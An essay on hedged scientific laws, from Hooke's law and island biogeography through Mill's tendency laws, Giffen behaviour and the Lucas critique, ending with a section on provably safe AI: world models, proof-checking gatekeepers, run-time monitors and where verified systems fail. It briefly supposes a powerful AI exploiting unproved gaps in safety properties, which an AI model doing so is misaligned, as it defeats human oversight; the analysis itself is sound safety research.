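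Holding for two values is a very weak requirement, however. The energy stored in the spring is ½kx², which is 100x² joules with x in metres. The false equation 10x is right for extensions of zero and 10 centimetres, where both equations give the same energy (0 and 1 joule respectively), and wrong everywhere in between. At 5 centimetres it gives twice the true energy. It still counts as invariant under the definition. Woodward and Hitchcock can answer that it has the lowest possible degree of invariance, but then only the degree separates it from the true equation. Lange makes the related objection that their account fails to separate laws from accidents.

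Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws*, raises a different problem, using an equation for the growth of populations:

dn/dt = rn(1 − n/K)

Here n is the number of animals, r their growth rate without competition, and K the largest number that the habitat can support. In a lake that can support 1,000 fish, with r at 0.5 a year, a population of 800 grows by 80 a year. If wardens remove 300 fish, the remaining 500 compete less, and growth rises to 125 a year. The equation doesn't cover the removal itself, but it gives the growth afterwards, so it seems to be invariant.

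Fenton-Glynn points out that it can fail with no interference at all. A few of the ways the 500 fish could be scattered in the lake might leave them unable to find mates or crowded round the same food. Populations can be so sensitive to such details that the number falls instead of rising. The second law of thermodynamics is a more extreme case, because its exceptions are extremely rare. It isn't strictly true that an ice cube *would* have melted if someone had put it in hot water, because the molecules might have been in one of the few arrangements that make the ice grow. Fenton-Glynn's solution is to treat such laws as approximations to probabilistic ones. This seems right, and very little is lost in the case of the ice. For the fish, someone would need to find out how rare the bad arrangements are.

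### Stability for a purpose

Lange also asks what would have happened in other circumstances, but about a whole set of laws at once. He calls a set of claims *stable* for a science if all of them would have stayed reliable under every supposition that is relevant to that science and consistent with the set. A claim is reliable if it is close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand.

Lange shows how this excludes accidents using two accidental truths, that all the wires on a table are copper and that all the pears on a tree are ripe. A set that includes the claim about the wires but not the one about the pears isn't stable. The supposition that either some wire had not been copper or some pear had not been ripe is consistent with everything in the set, but there is no reason to think that all the wires would still have been copper if it were true.

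His main example of a hedged law comes from island biogeography, the study of how species spread over islands and other isolated habitats. According to the area law, the number of species S of some group on an island depends on its area A:

S = cAᶻ

where c and z are constants for the group and the islands. With z at about 0.3, a typical value, an island ten times as large has about twice as many species. One explanation is that large islands support bigger populations, which are less likely to die out, and catch more animals that have strayed from elsewhere.

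If the Earth had no magnetic field, cosmic rays might have prevented life, and then no island would have had any species. Lange argues that this doesn't count against the area law, because biogeographers have no interest in such a world. If birds had organs that slightly weakened gravity, the law of gravitation would have failed, but the area law would still have held, since small islands would still have caught fewer stray animals. Lange concludes that if there are laws of island biogeography, they have a kind of necessity that doesn't come from physics.

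The appeal to interests is also the weak point of Lange's account. He puts deliberate human intervention outside the science's concerns. But people have brought so many plants to oceanic islands that the number of plant species has roughly doubled on many of them. A biogeographer who studies evolution can leave those plants out, while someone planning a nature reserve, which Lange mentions as one use of the area law, has to take them into account. So the same equation can be a law for one and not for the other, and scientists could protect a failing law by deciding that the cases where it fails fall outside their interests.

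### The accounts compared

The spring's failure under a four-kilogram load does not refute Hooke's law on any of these accounts, but they differ on what would refute it.

| Account | What would refute the law | What we can predict from it | Must exceptions be rare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completers | A kind of spring that no further conditions could make obey it | Nothing, until someone states the completer | No |
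| Explained exceptions | A failure with no independent explanation | Only that any failure has an explanation | No |
| Mechanism | A failure while the spring's mechanism works undisturbed | The extension, if we can tell that the mechanism is undisturbed | No |
| Normic laws | Failure in most springs | The extension of a typical spring, with high probability | Yes |
| Ranked worlds | Failure when nothing unexpected is going on | The extension, until we learn something unexpected | No, but they must be unexpected |
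| Invariance | Changes of load that never have the effect the equation gives | The effect of changing the load, within the known range | No |
| Stability | Errors too large for the users' purposes, in cases they care about | The extension, as accurately as those purposes require | Only in those cases |

The differences in the last column matter most in practice. A rule that depends on exceptions being rare is unreliable wherever someone has the means and a motive to make them common. Suppose customers in a hardware shop start regularly swinging from the spring balances. Soon most of the springs no longer fit the law, and a normic version of it is false, although nothing about steel has changed. The invariance version is still true, but it helps only a shopkeeper who knows what load each spring has carried.

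More recent work has moved towards explaining laws by their usefulness. David Lewis held that the laws are the axioms and theorems of whichever true system best combines simplicity with strength. The encyclopedia's February 2024 revision describes a version by Siegfried Jaag and Christian Loew (2020) in which invariance matters only so far as it makes a generalization useful to creatures with limited abilities. On this version, a regularity that held only in our cosmic epoch could still be a law. Isaac Wilhelm (2022) adds that a good system should be easy to calculate with, which helps to explain why sciences other than physics have their own laws. According to the same revision, philosophers have done too few detailed studies of laws in particular sciences, and the hedge may mean quite different things in physics, biology and economics.

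That suggestion fits the counterexamples. Counting is a sensible way to test a claim about birds but not one about sperm. Leavitt needed a mechanism when she knew almost nothing about her stars. The invariance account seems clearly the best for a spring, and makers of spring balances follow it in practice by printing the maximum load on the dial.

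## Tendency laws in economics

Economists can rarely state the limits within which their laws hold, as the maker of a spring balance can. They have relied instead on tendency laws, which describe what a cause contributes to an outcome even when other causes outweigh it. Mill's remark that heavy bodies tend to fall comes from an essay on economics in which he defended such laws.

### One motive at a time

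Mill published the essay in 1836 and reprinted it in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*. He argued that economists should study one cause at a time, deduce what it would do alone, and then correct the result for the other causes at work. The main cause they study is the desire for wealth. They reason about people who always prefer more wealth to less and are held back only by a dislike of work and a taste for expensive pleasures. Mill added that no economist was ever "so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted".

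Suppose weavers earn 20 shillings a week in one town and 15 in another. If they cared only about money and moving were free, they would move from the second town to the first until wages were equal. But weavers are attached to their homes. If it takes an extra 3 shillings a week to make one of them move, the migration will stop when the wage gap shrinks to 3 shillings. Mill calls the attachment to home a disturbing cause. He compares such causes to friction in mechanics, which people may at first have allowed for by guesswork and later learned to calculate.

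He thought economists had no better method because they can seldom experiment. To test directly whether restricting trade makes a nation poorer, they would need two nations alike in everything that affects wealth except their trade policy.

On this account, economic reasoning can be as exact as geometry. The assumptions strictly imply that the weavers stop moving when the gap is 3 shillings. A prediction about two real towns is uncertain because the economist may have overlooked something, such as a guild that keeps newcomers out. Mill warns that the more accurate her deductions are, the less likely she is to suspect that she has overlooked something.

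In *A System of Logic*, Mill calls a science exact only if its laws cover all the causes that affect its subject, including the small ones. By that standard, astronomy was once inexact, and the study of human nature still is. He thought the study of human nature could nevertheless predict what large groups will do, because individual peculiarities matter much less in them. That is reasonable when people act separately, but less so in a bank run, where one person's panic feeds another's.

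Mill is too confident about the last step of his method, in which the economist adds or subtracts the effects of the disturbing causes. Motives don't always add up the way forces do. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. The fine gave parents a second reason to be on time, besides consideration for the staff, but the number of late parents roughly doubled. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price that made lateness acceptable.

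### One market at a time

John Elliott Cairnes, an economist who developed Mill's method, held that economic doctrines assert "not what will take place, but what would or what tends to take place". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this as an early statement of the view that hedged laws describe normal tendencies. But "would" refers to what would happen without disturbances, while "tends to" refers to what a cause contributes when disturbances are present.

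Alfred Marshall made the ceteris paribus hedge a routine part of economics in his *Principles of Economics* (1890). He studied one market at a time and shut the inconvenient causes "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus" (a pound is an enclosure for stray animals). He assumed only that the economist could ignore these causes for the time being, not that they were inactive. His hedge is therefore mostly comparative, unlike Mill's, which is exclusive.

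Tea and coffee show what the method leaves out. Let p be the price of tea and q the price of coffee, and suppose that people buy

tea: 100 − 2p + q

coffee: 100 − 2q + p

If growers supply 60 units each of tea and coffee, both prices are 40. A bad harvest cuts the supply of tea to 45. An economist using Marshall's method holds the price of coffee at 40 and calculates that tea will rise to 47.5. But some tea drinkers switch to coffee, which raises the price of coffee and sends a few of them back to tea. Once both markets settle, tea costs 50 and coffee 45. Marshall's method gives the right direction and three quarters of the actual rise in the price of tea. It would be much less accurate for oil, whose price affects the price of almost everything else.

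### Hausman's inexact laws

In *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992; second edition 2023), Hausman defends a modern version of Mill's view. He first asks what "inexact" could mean. *The inexact science of economics* (2010), a summary of the book, lists several readings. An inexact law might be true within a margin of error, true of most people, or true of how things would be without interference. Hausman prefers to treat an inexact law as one with a vague *ceteris paribus* clause, whose content depends partly on context.

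He then sets four conditions for accepting such a law:

1. It is lawlike. Apart from the hedge, it is the sort of claim that could be a law and not an accident about some particular group.
2. It is reliable. Where economists apply it, it is mostly right once they have allowed for the interferences they know about.
3. It is refinable. Adding specific qualifications makes it more accurate or extends it to more cases.
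4. It is excusable. When it fails, economists can usually identify what interfered.

Pietroski and Rey's account had no condition like reliability, so it couldn't exclude the claim about cloudless skies.

### A subsidy that made people eat less rice

The law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, seems to meet all four conditions. Marshall reported a possible exception, which he credited to Robert Giffen. When bread rises in price, very poor families can no longer afford much meat, so they eat more bread, which is still their cheapest food. For a century nobody had good evidence of this outside a laboratory. In 1987 the economist George Stigler took the lack of exceptions as persuasive support for the law, since anyone who found one would be "assured of immortality, professionally speaking".

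*Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption* (Jensen and Miller, 2008) describes an experiment with 1,300 poor urban households in China. Half lived in Hunan, where the staple food is rice, and half in Gansu, where it is wheat. Jensen and Miller randomly assigned households to a control group or to one of three groups that received vouchers for 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off every 500 grams of rice in Hunan or wheat flour in Gansu. Rice cost about 1.2 yuan per 500 grams, so the largest subsidy cut its price by a quarter. The vouchers ran from June to October 2006. Interviewers asked what each person had eaten the previous day, once each before, during and after the subsidy.

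| Households in Hunan | Change in rice eaten when its price falls by 1 per cent |
|---|---|
| All | −0.22 per cent (possibly chance) |
| Up to 80 per cent of calories from rice | −0.45 per cent |
| More than 80 per cent of calories from rice | +0.61 per cent |

A rough calculation shows why cheaper rice can lead someone to eat less of it. In Hunan, a yuan bought about 1,400 calories of rice or 330 of pork. Suppose a man needs 1,800 calories a day, has 2 yuan to spend, and buys as much pork as he can without going hungry. He eats about 444 grams of rice and spends 0.93 yuan on pork. If the price of rice falls by a quarter, he can get his 1,800 calories with 412 grams of rice and 1.26 yuan of pork. Someone too poor to buy pork has nothing to switch to, so he eats more rice.

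Whether this refutes the law of demand depends on which other things must be equal. Economists usually mean people's money incomes and the prices of other goods. Random assignment made these about the same for households with and without vouchers, so the law, in its usual form, is false of many households in Hunan.

A defender could answer that the man's gain in purchasing power was a disturbing cause. Economists separate it out with the equation

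ε = ε\* − bη

where ε is the percentage change in the amount someone buys when the price rises by 1 per cent, and ε\* is what that change would be if extra money made up for the dearer price. The share of the budget spent on the good is b, and η is the percentage change in the amount bought when the household becomes 1 per cent richer. Consumer theory requires only that ε\* is not positive. With invented but possible values of −0.2 for ε\*, 0.5 for b and −1.3 for η, ε is +0.45, as in the middle row of the table.

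But cheaper rice *causes* the gain in purchasing power. Holding that gain fixed is like holding a driver's reaction time fixed to test whether alcohol causes accidents. It seems better to accept that the usual law has exceptions and that a different law, about ε\*, may have none. The second law is also testable. If someone took 0.27 yuan a day from the man when rice became cheaper, he could still just afford his old diet, and the theory implies that he would eat at least as much rice as before.

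Jensen and Miller regard their result as "a type of vindication" of consumer theory, which implies that people who are poor, but not too poor, will behave this way. This is largely right for Hunan, because they estimated the 80 per cent dividing line from the cost of a minimal diet. In Gansu, households as a whole followed the usual law, and exceptions appeared only in narrower groups, such as those that got 40 to 60 per cent of their calories from wheat flour. Jensen and Miller explain that most families in Gansu had hardly any meat to give up or add to, and that some could switch between home-made bread and noodles, which the vouchers didn't cover. These explanations are plausible, but they offered them after seeing the data, and they acknowledge the danger of searching many ranges for a result.

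### A nutrition project that didn't travel

The behaviour in Hunan depended on a particular arrangement of a cheap staple, a little meat and very little money. Cartwright (1999), in *Ceteris paribus laws and socio-economic machines*, thinks that economic regularities in general depend on similar arrangements and last only as long as those arrangements do. She calls such an arrangement a socio-economic machine, which is a nomological machine whose parts are people and institutions.

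One of her favourite examples begins with the Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project, which started in southern India in 1980. The project weighed young children, provided extra food and taught mothers how to make better use of what they had. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), an evaluation in 1994 found that malnutrition had fallen at an unprecedented rate in the project areas, mostly because of the project. The Bank used it as the model for a $67 million project in Bangladesh, which it approved in 1995.

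The Bangladesh project also looked like a success at first, because its own monitoring showed large falls in severe malnutrition. But malnutrition was falling across the country anyway. The share of young children who were too short for their age dropped from 64 per cent in the early 1990s to 45 per cent in the early 2000s. Pregnant women in the project areas gained as much weight as planned, but so did women in the control areas. Extra food did help children, especially the most malnourished. Mothers learned more about nutrition but often didn't apply it. The Bank's evaluators rated the outcome "moderately unsatisfactory".

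Cartwright's explanation, given in a talk and reported in *Making your policy work for you*, is that the project was teaching women who couldn't act on the advice, because in Bangladesh men obtain the household's food and in many extended families the mother-in-law controls how it is shared. *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012) criticizes the Bank for using a blueprint from Tamil Nadu. The Bank did change the plan, for example by cutting the project from 70 subdistricts to 40, but mainly to win over a reluctant government.

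Where a mother has no say over food, teaching her produces no improvement for the mother-in-law to reduce. Mill could still call the mother-in-law a disturbing cause, but subtraction is a poor description of her role. The project was more like a Daniell cell without a wire, which drives no current. The natural remedy is to teach whoever controls the food.

The explanation is plausible, but Cartwright gave it after the project had produced disappointing results, and the World Bank notes that gaps between knowledge and practice have many causes. It would be more convincing if the teaching had worked better in homes where mothers controlled the food. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright treats the case as part of the general problem of using good evidence that a policy worked somewhere to predict that it will work here.

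### When people respond to the policy

Mothers-in-law in Bangladesh controlled food before the project began. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described how a policy can instead fail by changing the behaviour that produced the regularity. His criticism of economic forecasting is known as the Lucas critique.

The best-known tendency law in economics is the Phillips curve. In 1958 A. W. Phillips reported that between 1861 and 1957 British wages had generally risen faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices. On their curve, a government that wanted 3 per cent unemployment would have to accept inflation of about 4.5 per cent a year. The curve later shifted, as they had warned it might.

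| United States | Unemployment (per cent) | Inflation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 1975 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 1980 | 7.1 | 13.5 |

In the 1960s, inflation rose as unemployment fell, much as the curve implied. By 1975 both were far higher than in 1965. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had explained in the late 1960s how this could happen. In a simple version of their account,

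π = πᵉ − a(u − u\*)

where π is inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expect, u unemployment, u\* the rate of unemployment at which inflation matches expectations, and a a positive constant. Let a be 1 and u\* be 5 per cent, and suppose that people expect stable prices. A government that pushes unemployment down to 3 per cent gets 2 per cent inflation. Once workers and firms expect 2 per cent, they build it into wages and prices, and keeping unemployment at 3 per cent now takes 4 per cent inflation, then 6. If the government settles for a steady 2 per cent instead, unemployment goes back to 5.

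Lucas generalized the point. An equation that economists fit to past data reflects decisions people made under past policies, and those decisions depended partly on what they expected the government to do. Workers who expect higher prices, for example, ask for higher wages. A new policy can change people's expectations, so the equation may fail as soon as a government uses it to choose that policy.

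The figures for the 1970s aren't a clean test, because oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74 and again in 1979, and these rises were disturbing causes in Mill's sense. The connection between unemployment and inflation didn't disappear, either. After the American central bank raised interest rates sharply, inflation fell to 3.2 per cent in 1983, but unemployment averaged 9.6 per cent that year. In Lucas's strictest models, where people foresee an announced policy and adjust at once, unemployment needn't have risen.

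In 1944, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo gave a reason why data can hide such a problem. He distinguished a factor's factual influence from its potential influence (Boumans 2014, *Haavelmo's epistemology for an inexact science*). A factor that could matter a great deal will leave little trace in the data if it has hardly varied. Expected inflation was probably such a factor in the United States in the early 1960s, when prices had been fairly stable for years.

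Lucas's remedy was to build models on things that policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. In Woodward's terms, he wanted equations that stay invariant when the government intervenes. But policy may change even tastes. When the day-care centres in Haifa stopped charging fines, parents kept arriving late.

### Excuses and discoveries

Critics have long complained that tendency laws protect economic theory from evidence, since an economist can blame any failed prediction on a disturbing cause. Mill sometimes invites this complaint, as when he wrote that checking an assumption against the facts of an actual case is "no part of the business of science at all" and belongs to its application. *Problems with Popper scholarship* (2010) makes a similar charge against Hausman. It interprets him as basing confidence in economic predictions on confidence in the axioms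 rather than on tests of the predictions, and rightly calls it absurd to think that results have no bearing on our confidence in the axioms.

But Mill also urged economists to compare their predictions with events as carefully as they could. He wrote that a discrepancy is often the only thing that draws their attention to an important cause they have overlooked. He thought an economist who can't explain the present state of trade should conclude that her system is not yet a safe guide.

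This defence works only if she goes on to look for the cause. Suppose the gap between the weavers' wages stays at 5 shillings. She learns nothing by saying only that something interfered, but if she suspects a guild, she can find out whether there is one and whether wages differ less in trades without guilds. Friedman and Phelps did better, because they identified the missing cause before the Phillips curve broke down. Stigler's argument is an example of how a law can seem safer than it is. Earlier researchers had mostly studied whole markets, and Jensen and Miller point out that other buyers in a market can hide the exceptional behaviour of poor families.

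Hausman's requirement that failures be excusable is therefore too easy to meet on its own, and his reliability requirement matters more. Even a correct list of causes may not be enough to guide a decision. Economists agree that oil prices and monetary policy both contributed to the inflation of the 1970s but disagree about how much each contributed, which a finance minister would have needed to know.

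## Safety guarantees and the conditions they assume

Some AI researchers want mathematical proofs that an AI system won't cause harm, because testing can find failures but can't show that none are left. As in Mill's reasoning about the weavers, the conclusion of such a proof follows strictly from its assumptions, but the proof applies to a real system only if those assumptions are true of that system.

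### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the model. If W is the set of all the courses of events that the model allows once the system is running, the verifier establishes that

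every w in W meets the specification

The actual course of events is then safe if it is in W. The proof doesn't establish that it is in W, so this is a further assumption, much like Hempel's proviso that the astronomer has left out no forces.

The model can be inexact. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be a *sound over-approximation* where possible, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and perhaps more. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" is true whether the temperature is 20 or 45. If every behaviour the model allows is safe, then every behaviour of the real system is safe too. Pedestrians are hard to predict, so the model can allow a range of actions without assigning them probabilities. The drawback is that the verifier may fail to prove a safe system safe because of an unsafe behaviour that occurs only in the model.

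Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only proof can reliably control an AI far more intelligent than people, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics".

The design doesn't require anyone to trust the AI. The AI proposes an action, such as running a program or synthesizing a strand of DNA, and attaches a proof that the action meets the specification. Secure hardware checks the proof and allows the action only if it is valid. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. For Metamath, a language for formal proofs, the checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. The checker is about 300 lines of code,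 so a person can read it even if nobody could read the proof.

In a small demonstration from his talk, Tegmark and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted a program from it, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those used in training. Addition is an unusually easy case because arithmetic fully specifies the right answer and the proof concerns only the program.

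Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Their argument works for a fully specified computer program but not for a machine in the world, where the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation. For example, nobody can prove from the laws of mechanics alone that a car will stop within 35 metres, because those laws allow ice on the road, whether or not there is any.

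### Stopping a car

On a level road, a car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of

d = v² / 2μg

where v is its speed, g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road. (The mass cancels out, because a heavier car has more energy to lose but also presses harder on the road.) At 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour, this gives:

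| Friction | Typical surface | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Dry asphalt | 29 m |
| 0.58 | Some damp asphalt | 35 m |
| 0.2 | Packed snow | 102 m |
| 0.15 | Ice | 136 m |
| 0.05 | Wet ice | 408 m |

An engineer who guarantees that the car will stop within 35 metres assumes a coefficient of friction above about 0.58. Ice is a disturbing factor, and she has to decide how to handle it.

She can assume that there is no ice. Her world model then contains only roads with good grip, and the proof is valid but doesn't apply on an icy morning. This is an exclusive hedge, and it would be reasonable for a vehicle that never leaves a heated warehouse.

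Alternatively, she can limit how slippery the road can be in the model. A model that allows any friction from 0.15 upwards covers snow and a good deal of ice, but it guarantees only that the car will stop within 136 metres. If the car must always be able to stop within 35 metres, it can't go faster than about 10 metres a second, even on a dry road. The model is also a sound over-approximation only if friction never falls below 0.15, and on wet ice it can. Allowing friction down to zero would be sound, but the model would then guarantee no maximum stopping distance.

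Her remaining option is to watch for ice while the car is running and switch to something safer if it appears. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for driverless cars. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and if they don't, a backup system takes over, with fewer rules to satisfy and weaker assumptions about the road. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, describes a similar combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. Engineers then only have to prove that the main controller never leaves the situations from which the backup can recover, rather than that it is always safe.

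The car's recovery depends on when it detects the ice. If it does so half a second after reaching the ice, it has already gone 10 metres, and at a friction coefficient of 0.2 it needs another 102 metres to stop. So it has to check the road ahead. If it checks ten times a second, it covers 2 metres between checks, and it must start braking while it still has at least 37 metres of road confirmed to have good grip. The 35-metre guarantee now depends on sensors that might misclassify black ice as wet asphalt.

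None of this helps with a factor that the engineer has left out. Suppose she has correctly established that friction is at least 0.6, so the car can stop within 34 metres on a level road. On a downhill slope of 5 per cent, gravity pulls the car forwards, and with friction at 0.6 it needs 37 metres. The guarantee fails because her model omitted slope, even though friction stayed within its bound and the laws of mechanics held exactly.

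Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for such mistakes with a probability. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a car that takes ten steps a second and an ε of one in a million, this is about 96 per cent over an hour and 70 per cent over ten hours. But no proof supplies the value of ε. Someone has to estimate it from experience, and a year of driving in Arizona gives little idea of how often a car in Norway will meet something the model doesn't include.

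### True laws and incomplete models

Some objections to these guarantees concern whether the model's laws are true, and others whether the model includes everything that matters. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dickson's remark that physics has no complete set of symbolic rules also concerns the laws. Dalrymple and colleagues reply by citing Carroll's argument that known physics covers everyday conditions, and they would have the specification forbid moving the system outside them. This seems a good reply, since Newton's laws still give the right braking distance more than a century after Einstein replaced them.

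Most of Dickson's case concerns the model, and this part is harder to answer. To predict by simulation how a new virus will affect a person, biologists would have to measure the body's initial state and then simulate its roughly 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading team simulated 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell. Someone with a valid proof about a machine also still needs to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden back door.

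Dickson also discusses NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified properties of its onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect code would leave the other 80 per cent of the risk.

Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't need to verify whatever system they happen to have. For example, a DNA synthesizer could refuse to make any sequence that isn't on an approved list, and proving that it obeys the list wouldn't require simulating a human body. This is a real improvement, but safety still depends on the experts who write the list getting the biology right, and the proof doesn't cover their judgement.

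Ammann answers that a model can be coarse. She thinks it would be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell to establish that the virus can't infect people. Because this test is an over-approximation, it would also exclude some useful gene therapies. But it covers only infection, and Dickson had pointed out that a sequence can do harm in other ways.

Omohundro compares verified AI to bridges. Engineers have built millions of bridges using explicit rules and tables of material properties, and very few fall down. But bridges also show the problem with incomplete models. In March 2024 the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. The steel behaved as expected from mechanics, but the bridge dated from the 1970s and its piers had no protection that could stop a ship of that size.

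In response to *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (Omohundro 2024), Jobst Heitzig wrote that people can prove things only about models, and that since every model is somewhat wrong, it is unclear what a proof about one guarantees. He suggested reasoning about the worst case. Over-approximation does this and partly answers his concern, because a very inexact model can still include what actually happens. But only evidence about the road can show whether the model's worst case is as bad as the worst case there.

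Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer who develops software-testing tools, took part in the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, but rejects its core claims. He doesn't believe anyone will find over-approximations that are both sound and informative for the properties that matter. He also complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI to argue that it is needed. Ammann concedes much of this. She thinks the method suits electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. This excludes many uses of AI that people worry about.

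A guarantee that holds only on roads with good grip is still worth having, and the car needs a monitor to detect when the grip is good enough for it to apply. Hatfield-Dodds approves of run-time monitoring, but he goes too far in saying it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. His remark does show that the word "guarantee" can mislead someone who doesn't read the conditions.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, a company that tests its cars for a million miles in Arizona has assumed that roads will have good grip, perhaps without noticing. If an engineer writes that assumption down as "friction above 0.58", other people can check whether it holds.

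### Where verified software has failed

Experience with verified software supports the critics' view of where failures occur, but it also shows that proofs are worth having. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). Its developers proved that its code meets an abstract specification. According to seL4's documentation, this rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

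The original proof, reported in *seL4*, assumed that the hardware, the boot code, the assembly code and the compiler (which translates a program into instructions for the processor) were correct. The developers later extended the proof to the translated code on some processors, so they no longer have to trust the compiler there. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct and that the hardware works properly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, advises people to understand such assumptions "because this is where fault can still occur".

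In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified systems in which several computers keep shared data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the layer that connected the verified code to the operating system and the network, and five were in the specifications or the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols themselves, which are hard to get right. In one system, the verified part relied on the network never delivering the same message twice, but the connecting layer didn't ensure this.

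Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows. This can happen even if the verified software has no errors. The proof assumes that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them, which is a hedged law that holds only while the memory cells are well shielded from disturbance.

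From 2012 to 2017, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers couldn't break, including some for a helicopter. Researchers still attack verified systems to look for false assumptions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme that Ammann directs. Under a funding call described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams must state their assumptions and the threats they consider, and a separate team then tries to break each system they verify.

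### Cheaper proofs

Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann 2026). The effort required was long the main reason so few people verified software, but it is now falling fast. By late 2026, AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs of major theorems that mathematicians had failed for decades to prove. In a 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models also wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third.

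Dickson expected that AI would help much less with modelling than with proving, and so far he seems to be right. One of Ammann's examples illustrates the difference. Earlier in 2026, a team used AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. That property is important, but a program that copied every file unchanged would also have it. A proof checker can't detect that a specification leaves out something its writers wanted.

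In the plan for the programme, Ammann accepts that as proving gets easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One aim of the plan is to build tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases. Ammann also treats Dickson's question, whether a proof is really about the system in front of someone, as an open problem.

The Safeguarded AI programme has changed direction since it began in 2024. Its original aim was to show that AI could control physical systems, such as energy networks, under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had dropped an £18 million machine-learning project because it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without its help (ARIA, 2025). It later cancelled a planned second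 round of physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is an urgent problem and a sensible place to start, since engineers can describe a program's digital surroundings much more completely than they can describe a road. Some of the theory teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are still working on languages for over-approximating a wide range of systems. But with the shift to cybersecurity, the programme will produce less evidence about physical systems, where incomplete models are the greatest worry.

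### Limits that software can't change

Some researchers have recently looked for safety bounds in physics, which would avoid having to model what an AI system is thinking or trying to do. Thermodynamics is one source of such bounds. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A data centre that draws a megawatt therefore can't erase more than about 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits a second, whatever software it runs.

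That limit is real but too loose to be useful. A megawatt can power about 1,400 Nvidia H100 chips, which together perform roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would allow about 250,000 times as many operations on the same power. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such limits as yardsticks "far beyond current hardware".

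*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses limits on power, bandwidth and storage to rule out one kind of runaway self-improvement. Roughly, suppose that a system's capability I grows no faster than

dI/dt = Φ(I) φ(t)

where φ(t) depends on the physical resources available and Φ(I) on how much existing capability speeds up further growth. If φ is bounded and Φ(I) is proportional to I, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. If Φ(I) is proportional to I², it can. This is a proper proof, but it excludes very little that anyone fears. A system whose capability doubled every month would satisfy the condition and would still be 16 million times as capable after two years. The proof also needs Φ, which describes how AI research works and isn't a law of physics.

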